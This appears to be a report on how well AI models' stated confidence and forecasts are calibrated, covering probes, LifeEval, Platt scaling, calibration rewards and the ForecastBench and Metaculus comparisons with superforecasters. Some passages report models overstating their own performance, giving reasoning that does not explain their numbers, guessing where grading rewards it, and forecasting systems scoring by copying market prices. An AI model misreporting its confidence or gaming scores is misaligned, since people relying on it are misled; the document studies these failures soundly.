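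The results for GLM-4.5-Air are better evidence of hidden information, because the probe also discriminated better than the model's written numbers, and correcting those numbers can't improve their discrimination. The probe's advantage was about 11 percentage points even after the researchers removed responses in which the model had stated a probability during its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage that remained after a similar check was too small to distinguish from chance.

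Two companies with a stake in the result carried out the study. Eternis makes the forecasting model, and Goodfire develops tools for examining the inside of AI systems. Goodfire's AI platform ran the experiments, with human feedback. An independent replication would be useful.

### Stated confidence against known probabilities

Most tests of calibration need hundreds of settled questions because each outcome is only a yes or a no. Michael and colleagues avoided needing so many by asking about something whose probability is known. Their test, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then compare the model's stated probability with the real one, which they get from American life tables.

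They tested eleven models, five sold as "reasoning" models and six ordinary chat models. The two groups guessed about equally well. On average, the reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right and the chat models' had a 52.8% chance, while the best possible guesses would have had a 56.8% chance. The reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, almost exactly right, but the chat models' averaged 66.5%, about 14 points too high.

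The models' confidence also changed too little with the difficulty of the question. When a guess had to fall within one year, they stated 34% confidence on average, but the true chance was under 10%. When it had to fall within twenty years, they stated 81% and the true chance was 92%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Any confidence level that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so the effect can occur without a bias towards boldness.

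The same pattern appeared when the researchers added five sets of ordinary questions. Across all six sets, the models' stated confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam and when judging whether a given answer was false, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. If this carries over to intelligence work, the confidence labels will be least reliable on the hardest questions, which are often where officials most need help.

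The results have limits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, several generations ago, and may have seen the life tables in their training data. The researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable answer, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses such as "maybe", which may have been some of the most honest in the study, because they had no rule for scoring them.

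Another kind of test compares estimates of performance made before and after a task. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes an experiment by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. People and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted American football games and Academy Awards, and identified drawings. Both groups overestimated how well they would do. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimates, so someone who had expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate 16. The chatbots' estimates did not fall and, if anything, rose. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

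Gemini was the most overconfident, and Anthropic's Sonnet tended to be the least. The researchers collected the data over two years, so the result did not depend on one version of a chatbot, but the versions are now old. They also asked the models about their total scores, and a model that misjudges its total may still give lower confidence to the answers it gets wrong.

### A measurement or a learned phrase

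A language model writes a confidence level such as "95%" the same way it writes any other word, by choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. People usually state confidence in round numbers, often high ones, so a model trained on their writing could produce a plausible figure that is unrelated to its chance of being right. Training on human feedback may make high figures more common if people prefer assured answers.

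Some of the confidence levels that chat models state look very much like habit. On LifeEval, 91% of them were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Qwen3-32B's repeated 95% fits the same pattern. The clearest case is Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from 2024, whose stated confidence hardly changed as LifeEval's questions got harder. Its overconfidence grew by almost exactly one percentage point for each percentage point of added difficulty.

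Many recent models tend to state higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so the numbers cannot be pure habit. On LifeEval, stated confidence had an average correlation with the true probability of 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. DeepSeek's and Sonnet's numbers separated right from wrong trivia answers very well, and Eternis-Forecaster's written numbers did so as well as a probe did. However, the numbers are often too high or too low as probabilities.

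Rounding discards some of that information, but part of what is lost can be recovered. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other numbers. Suppose it gave 60% to "95", 30% to "85" and 10% to "70". The weighted average is 89.5%, which is finer-grained than the number it wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this kind of weighting worked best of the methods they compared, without extra computation, though it requires access to token probabilities.

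Evaluators can test a confidence method by discarding the least confident answers and measuring how accurate the rest are. If the method gives only a few distinct confidence values, the test produces only a few points on a graph, and the evaluator must decide how to join them. In one study, repeated sampling ranked first when the points were joined one way and last when they were joined another. A vendor's claim to have the best confidence method may therefore depend on how the points were joined, which few buyers would think to ask about.

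It is harder to say what the number measures. It may reflect how hard the question is for anyone, rather than how likely this particular model is to get it right. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, which suggests that only some of the information was specific to the model. Kumaran found that stated confidence follows readiness to commit to an answer, which suggests that this readiness also influences the number.

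Putting the estimate into words can lose more information. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models express risk in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for conveying likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. No model scored above 0.40 for conveying uncertainty. If these scores are a fair guide, a model may use "likely" correctly without showing readers how firm that judgement is.

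### Whether the written reasoning explains the number

A model's written reasoning doesn't always seem to reflect what its forecast depends on, so a reader who doubts an 80% may not learn from the reasoning where the number came from. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by removing news articles one at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

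That share may be too high. Each probability was an average of only three responses, so some of the shifts could be random, and nobody would expect the reasoning to change in those cases. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss the loss of one important sentence. Even so, the size of the change in the forecast was only weakly related to the size of the change in the reasoning.

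The model was much more likely to acknowledge evidence that the researchers added. They had another AI write one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The model accepted and cited the false article on 81% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. These citations help anyone auditing the reasoning, but a single fabricated article usually moved the forecast, which may matter more to agencies whose adversaries plant false reports.

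In another experiment, the researchers made a larger Eternis model answer at once, without reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same as when it reasoned at length, and on two-thirds of the questions it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Reasoning models were better calibrated on LifeEval, which seems to conflict with this result, but LifeEval compared different models, which may differ in many other ways, not one model with and without its reasoning. At least for this forecaster, the model mostly did not arrive at its stated confidence through the explanation printed above it.

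### Which methods suit a long report

Most of these tests used one short answer per question, but an analytic report may contain forty claims. Readers would learn very little from a single confidence level for the whole report. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, about four would be false, and the chance that all forty were true would be only 1.5%. The system therefore has to attach a confidence level to each claim.

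| Method | Access needed | Use in a report with many claims |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | Only for claims recast as questions with fixed options |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One extra call per claim; works better with marked examples |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | Cheapest; the model writes a number beside each claim |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Several questions and answers per claim; misses repeated errors |
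| Probe | Internal activations and many marked answers | Cheap once trained, but needs training on claims of the same kind |

Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to longer text. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured how well the answers agreed. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each one was true. With two questions per claim, a forty-claim report would need 240 extra answers, so an agency might reserve the method for its key judgements.

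Verbalised confidence, which the model states in its answer, is more practical for the rest. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. The evidence supported 83 of the 100 claims and contradicted five. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 90%. Confidence was lower for the contradicted claims, but a reader who saw 83% would hardly have expected an error. The size of the gap is uncertain because only five claims were contradicted.

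Biographical facts are also easier to split into separate claims than analytic judgements are. "The ceasefire will hold because the army is short of ammunition" contains a forecast, a factual claim and a claim about causes. A confidence figure beside the sentence could refer to any of the three, and splitting the sentence loses the connection between them.

Checking the claims afterwards is also difficult. In the biography test, Claude Sonnet 5 compared each of DeepSeek's claims with the person's Wikipedia article and marked 20 as contradicted. People who inspected those 20 overturned 15, so the automatic check had reported four times as many false claims as they could confirm.

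## How a model's confidence can be corrected or trained

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then post-train it to be a useful assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer or that match an answer key. Post-training often makes the model more capable but its confidence less accurate. Developers can adjust the confidence numbers afterwards, change the reward so that the model gets the most for reporting its confidence honestly, or reword the answer so that readers infer the right probability.

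### How post-training spoils calibration

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, compared how the model answered multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Before post-training, the probabilities it gave to the answer options closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards the match was clearly worse. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem a year earlier in an Anthropic model trained on human feedback.

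Post-training can make a model less well calibrated, probably because it changes the scoring rule. Pre-training scores the model on each token with the logarithmic score, a strictly proper rule that favours honest probabilities. Post-training often uses rewards without this property. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first had only pre-training. The second had also learned to imitate example answers, which uses a proper score too. The third had then learned from pairs of answers with one marked as better, and it was less well calibrated than the other two.

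Further training can improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some datasets but improved on more of them. The effect probably depends more on what the training rewards than on how much training there is.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training makes some errors unavoidable, because many facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but they argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing instead. Most tests give one point for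 a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76. A developer choosing by score would pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

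One proposed remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests, which developers already compete on, instead of adding more tests for false statements. Each question would include a confidence threshold, t, and the model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is:

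q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

This is positive only when q is above 75%. At 80%, answering has an expected gain of 0.2 points, and at 60% it has an expected loss of 0.6. In the example, the cautious model still scores 70, while the guesser loses 72 points for its 24 wrong answers and ends with 4.

The rule is simple to add to an existing test, but it checks confidence at only one threshold. A model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and they get the same score if they are right. The rule also suits trivia better than forecasting, because a 60% chance that a ceasefire will hold is useful to an official, but "I don't know" usually isn't.

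### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and adjusts its numbers. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, does this with two constants. It converts the stated probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), then multiplies by a slope a and adds a constant b:

corrected log-odds = a × ln[p/(1 − p)] + b

Converting the result back gives the corrected probability. The developer chooses the values of a and b that give the best logarithmic score on a set of settled questions.

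A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling probabilities towards 50%, while a slope above 1 pushes them away from 50%. The constant corrects a lean towards "yes" or "no". For example, a constant of −0.5 with a slope of 1 turns 50% into 38%.

A correction with a slope of 0.6 and a constant of 0 lowers a stated 95% to about 85%. The stated odds are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Multiplying that by 0.6 gives 1.77, the log-odds of the corrected probability.

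| Stated probability | Corrected, with slope 0.6 and constant 0 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94% |
| 95% | 85% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 2% | 9% |

A slope of about 0.45 and a constant of about 0.14 would move 99% to 90% and 10% to 30%, turning System C, the overconfident system from the scoring examples, into System B. The method also offers a safer version of the Canadian analysts' correction, which turned 75% into 90% and 90% into certainty. A slope of 2 also turns 75% into 90%, but it turns 90% into about 99%, so one miss no longer receives an infinite logarithmic penalty.

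As long as the slope is positive, Platt scaling keeps the judgements in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

### One slope for every kind of question

Applying a single slope to every question can also damage forecasts that were already good. Suppose a system is overconfident on political questions and needs a slope of 0.6 there, but correctly estimates a 2% chance that armed conflict in a country will jump tenfold within a month. Applying the political slope to the conflict forecast raises it to 9%, more than four times the correct figure.

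The fitted slope would be a compromise between the two kinds of question, and wrong for both. Kevin Murphy (2026), a computer scientist (not the Allan Murphy who split the Brier score), tried to avoid this in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*. His system is an AI agent that searches the web for evidence and updates a probability and a written summary after each step. Its questions come from nine sources, including prediction markets, economic databases and records of armed conflict. The correction uses the same slope and constant for every source, plus an extra constant for each one. A penalty keeps the extra constants small unless the data strongly support them, so a source with few settled questions stays close to the general correction.

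Murphy tested the correction on 400 past questions, some with several deadlines, which gave 791 outcomes. The results use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score). Higher is better, and always saying 50% scores 50. In the tests below, both forecasters also received market prices or historical base rates where these existed.

| Forecaster | No correction | One correction for all | Correction by source |
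|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 65.2 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| Full agent | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The plain model gained 2.7 points from correction by source, a statistically significant improvement. The full agent gained 0.4 points from either correction, which could easily be chance. The agent may have had less to correct because it had looked up the relevant data.

Murphy says that the single correction hurt the plain model by shrinking its extreme forecasts too far. The figures barely support this. The loss of 0.2 points was not significant, and the single correction helped slightly on the database questions, where base rates are most extreme. The 2.7 points are also doubtful, because the same version of the paper elsewhere reports 70.6 for the uncorrected model, which is better than the corrected 67.9, perhaps because the prompts differed.

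Murphy is more cautious in a later revision, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which reports no clear overall gain for the agent's main model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and small preliminary gains for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Murphy also warns that the test may overstate the correction's benefit. Each forecast was corrected using constants fitted to all the others, which could include the same question with a different deadline. The test therefore doesn't show how well the correction would work on new questions.

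Giving each source its own constant also solves only part of the problem, because a constant moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction. Bringing the conflict forecast back from 9% to 2% takes a constant of about −1.56, which would turn a 50% forecast for that source into 17%. That is harmless if the model hardly ever forecasts 50% on the source's questions. But Murphy notes that the model tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, an economic database. If those errors occur at both ends of the scale, each source needs its own slope, and estimating the slopes reliably would take more settled questions.

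### Training with a proper score

Adjusting the numbers afterwards can't help much if the model hasn't learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried to teach it this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned more. Developers usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence as well and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence, then:

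reward = y − (p − y)²

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected reward works out as:

q² − (p − q)²

The second term is zero when the model's stated confidence equals q, its true chance of being right. The first term grows with q, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that chance is 60%, its expected score is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.21 for stating 99%.

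With the Brier score, a model gains nothing by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. Its Brier score would be perfect, but its reward would be 0, and an honest attempt never has a lower expected reward. The model can gain this way under the logarithmic score. If it has a 60% chance of being right, an honest answer has an expected reward of about −0.07, so it would do better to write nonsense and mark it 0%.

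The RLCR reward is closely related to the grading rule of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose their rule is rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold t. The score averaged over every threshold from 0 to 100% is then exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore tests confidence along the whole scale, which a single threshold can't do.

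Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence, as an analyst does.

| Version of the model | Right answers | Pairs ranked correctly | Brier score | ECE |
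|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 54% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 69% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The ordinary reward made the model much more accurate but left its stated confidence useless. The model was wrong 37% of the time, and its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, the same scores it would get by writing "100%" beside every answer. With RLCR, accuracy was less than one percentage point lower and the ECE was close to zero.

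The RLCR model's discrimination was still modest. If it had always stated 62%, its Brier score would have been about 0.24, not much worse than its actual 0.21. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the model no longer claiming certainty. In a separate experiment on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 with the ordinary reward to 0.10 with RLCR.

RLCR also made the model less likely to give high confidence to contradictory answers when it was asked the same question several times. An official who asked twice whether a ceasefire would hold would be less likely to get a confident "yes" and then a confident "no".

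*RL-ARC* (October 2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for a right answer, but it uses both the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning and the figure it attaches to its answer.

### Choosing words that readers will interpret correctly

Linguistic calibration adjusts the wording of a report to keep readers from misjudging words such as "likely". A text is linguistically calibrated if people make calibrated probability estimates after reading it.

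In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues introduced a way to train for this by scoring the forecasts that readers made after reading a model's long answers. Collecting enough human forecasts for training would have been too expensive, so they trained the model with substitutes and then tested it with people. People's forecasts were better calibrated with this model than with strong alternatives trained for factual accuracy, and were about as accurate or more accurate. Band and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to scientific questions. They also report that the model made calibrated claims when it wrote biographies, a task left out of its training, though simulated readers did the scoring in that test.

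*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that edits the model's finished answer instead of retraining the model.

1. A group of language models reads the answer and estimates how likely it sounds to be true. The spread of their estimates stands for how far readers would disagree.
2. Platt scaling corrects the average of those estimates, using past answers already marked right or wrong. The spread stays as it was.
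3. The software searches a list of hedging phrases for the ones whose usual interpretation is closest to the corrected estimate, in both average and spread.
4. Another language model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

If an answer sounds 95% certain but similar answers have been right only 70% of the time, the method might replace "The ceasefire will hold" with "The ceasefire will probably hold". The method can also estimate the answer's original confidence from token probabilities or the agreement among repeated answers, instead of from the tone of the text.

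Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on exam questions, reading comprehension and questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest improvements were 58% in calibration and 66% in faithfulness, a new measure of how surprised readers would be to learn the truth. Faithfulness gives more weight to surprise when all readers interpreted the text the same way, so a wrong answer that every reader takes as confident scores much worse than one that half of them take as a guess.

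The main weakness is that language models, acting as the readers, judged what each hedging phrase means and how confident the answers sounded. Human readers may disagree, just as the Dutch analysts and officer cadets disagreed with the official meaning of "remote chance". The results show that the method can make an answer sound suitably confident to other models. Band and colleagues' test on people is better evidence that such training helps human readers, though it is two years older.

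An intelligence agency has less need for a large stock of hedging phrases because it has an official list. Once the system has a corrected probability, it can look up the matching term in Directive 203 or the Probability Yardstick.

### Corrections on unfamiliar subjects

All these methods are trained on questions with known answers, and they work best on more questions of the same kind. To measure how much worse the methods work on other kinds of questions, Damani and colleagues tested the models trained on HotpotQA on six other sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. They also tested three ways of adding confidence to the ordinary model afterwards, using either a probe or a second language model trained to predict whether its answers were right.

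| Source of the confidence level | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a probe | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a second model trained on the Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a second model trained on the logarithmic score | 0.07 | 0.24 |
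| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

All four methods designed to improve confidence do well on HotpotQA, so those results may give a buyer little reason to prefer one over another. The differences were clearer on unfamiliar questions, where the probe was scarcely better than the model before reinforcement learning. RLCR did best, with roughly half that model's error. It could tell good answers from bad ones almost as well as on HotpotQA, ranking 68% of pairs correctly. But its stated confidence was much less accurate than on HotpotQA, missing the observed accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

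Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better because the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, and because its confidence had to keep adapting as its accuracy improved during training. They did not test these explanations separately. In the mathematics experiment, some versions were first trained on examples of written reasoning about uncertainty. These versions had the best calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but their accuracy on those tasks dropped sharply.

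A correction fitted to one subject can make a model's confidence levels less accurate on another. Of the judgements to which System B gave 90% confidence, for example, 97% proved true on elections but only 80% on weapons. A developer with only the election record would conclude that the system was too cautious and raise its 90% to 97%. On weapons, the gap between the stated confidence and the share of judgements that proved true would then grow from 10 percentage points to 17.

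Readers may also trust the new number more because someone has corrected it. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes another way to adjust confidence after training, warns that better calibration may increase people's trust in answers that can still be wrong. On weapons, the 97% would falsely reassure readers even though the developer had followed the procedure.

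An agency can reduce this risk by fitting the correction to its own judgements on the same subject, once their outcomes are known, and testing it on later ones before publishing the corrected numbers. This is feasible for elections and ceasefires, which produce clear outcomes within months, but an agency may never have enough known outcomes to fit a correction for secret weapons programmes.

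## How well machine forecasts of real events are calibrated

The strongest test of a model's confidence is forecasting events that have not happened yet, such as predicting in October whether a ceasefire will hold until March, because the answers cannot have been in the training data. Good calibration on past questions does not prove that a model's forecasts will be well calibrated, since a high score on trivia may partly reflect memory.

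Researchers often take a shortcut by testing models on past events that happened after their training data ends. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, give three reasons to distrust such tests. First, they soon go out of date because newer models' training data includes the answers. Second, the end date of a model's training data is only an estimate, and post-training may add later facts. Third, developers have a financial reason to exaggerate their results, and outsiders can't easily tell when someone has tuned a system to a fixed set of questions. Their own benchmark uses only questions about future events.

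### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, runs ForecastBench as a continuous contest.

1. Every night, software collects yes-or-no questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Five are sources of regularly updated data, such as ACLED, which records armed conflict and protests.
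2. Every two weeks the software releases a new set of questions, and AI teams have 24 hours to submit probabilities.
3. A market question asks for one forecast, the chance that the event will happen. A dataset question comes from a template, for example whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and asks for forecasts at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.
4. As answers arrive, the software scores the forecasts and updates a public leaderboard.

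The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who took part in a 200-question survey in July 2024. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

Today's systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so ForecastBench adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an informal analysis that its pseudonymous author posted on a forecasting forum with the code, explains how this works for market questions. If p is the forecast, m the market price on the day forecasts are due and y the outcome, then:

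adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

Suppose the market price implies a 70% chance that a ceasefire will hold, a forecaster says 80%, and it holds. The forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09. The adjusted score is the first minus the second, or −0.05, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 of their market questions that now have answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100, for an adjusted score of about −0.017. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from forecasters' results.

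### From a clear human lead to probable parity

In the 2024 round, the superforecasters clearly beat every language model. Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, only roughly matched the public's median forecast.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters' lead over the best AI systems had shrunk to 0.017 Brier points by January 2026. (The match with the figure above is a coincidence.) Models had gained about 0.015 points in a year, so the paper projects parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

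Two systems, one from xAI and one from the forecasting company Cassi, shared second place. xAI gave an early version of its Grok model the question and some search tools, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then turns their reasoning into a final probability.

AI systems probably reached parity with superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first model to rank above the superforecasters. Another 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that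 covers only dataset questions.

A "statistically indistinguishable" result does not prove equal accuracy, especially with so few human forecasts to compare. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. The other companies' p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Market and dataset questions count equally, so half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on 57 questions. Dominus's 95% interval for their adjusted score on those questions runs from −0.035, far better than the market, to −0.002, barely better.

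The institute similarly warned that it last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, and that its statistical method for extending the comparison to the present gets less reliable with time. Rankings may also change as more questions are resolved. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead.

The published scores are also hard to compare over time. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, on which higher is better. Between April and August, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. It fell because the software adds back the average difficulty of the whole pool of market questions before converting an adjusted score to the index, and that average had risen by 37%. The superforecasters' August score can be fairly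 compared with Cassi's 76.6 from the same month, but not with their own April score.

### The dispute over the comparison

The sharpest critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it objects that improving machines are being compared with people's performance from two years earlier. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, although trials have found that they do better in teams. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment adds that about eight people answered each question, while even a basic commercial order uses 16 or more.

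The institute concedes that the baseline is old, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until it publishes the results, the comparison depends on forecasts that 39 people made in July 2024. The old baseline hurts the humans, but the design also helps them. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the benchmark compares single models with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This objection is somewhat weaker now that the leading AI entries also combine several forecasts.

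Another objection is that, with enough entries, some AI system will pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a respondent to one of the institute's surveys who expected this to happen eventually. Dominus counted 527 entries with enough settled market questions to test. Dominus exempts Cassi from the usual correction for multiple tests because the institute had already named it publicly. But the institute named Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, which shared many questions with Dominus's test, so luck may have raised its score. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the general rise, because systems from several companies reached the human score within months of each other.

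Good Judgment's best objection is that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and ForecastBench has few such questions. The institute values market questions because they often call for judgement about one-off events, but two of its own examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database or climate record would help a great deal with either. The institute has not really answered this objection. Developers also now know the dataset templates and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024.

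Metaculus runs a tournament that avoids several of these problems. Ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions as the AI systems in the same period. The Pros can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the organisers hide from the AI systems. Metaculus then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best AI systems. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the AI systems' combined probability for the actual outcome by the Pros' combined probability, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100.

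| Tournament | AI team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means roughly that the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability 22% higher in relative terms, such as 61% where the machines gave 50%. A score of −0.26 is a difference of about 0.3%, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for it. Four of the ten Pros still beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring.

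An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to the public, for the first time in September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Before that result, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had already withdrawn an earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though de Neufville now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

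On this evidence, machines and people quite likely forecast this kind of question about equally well. The live Metaculus results matter more than ForecastBench's because the people forecast at the same time as the machines and under better conditions.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question as it stood ten days before forecasts are due, so a system could do well by repeating that price. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came close to doing so. Good Judgment quotes figures from the institute showing that the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The scoring that Karger and colleagues designed also temporarily helps systems that copy the price, because until a market question settles, the software scores forecasts by their distance from the latest market price.

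Dominus worked out what copying is worth on settled market questions, using the Brier Index as it stood in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models run without the tools that outside teams use. When they weren't given the market price, they did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. They improved by about 16 points with the price, but would have done even better by simply using it as their forecast.

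Dominus slightly overstates its headline finding, which is that 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they "were handed" and that none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. The test used the price on the due date, which was ten days more recent and more accurate than the one the forecasters saw. In a fairer comparison, using the price they saw, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than someone repeating that price. Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying, since a good independent forecast would often be close to it too.

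Copying market prices therefore explains why many mediocre systems score respectably, but not how Cassi matched the superforecasters, who also saw the prices. One superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi uses the price openly. When its own forecast differs a lot from the market's, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it, which improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

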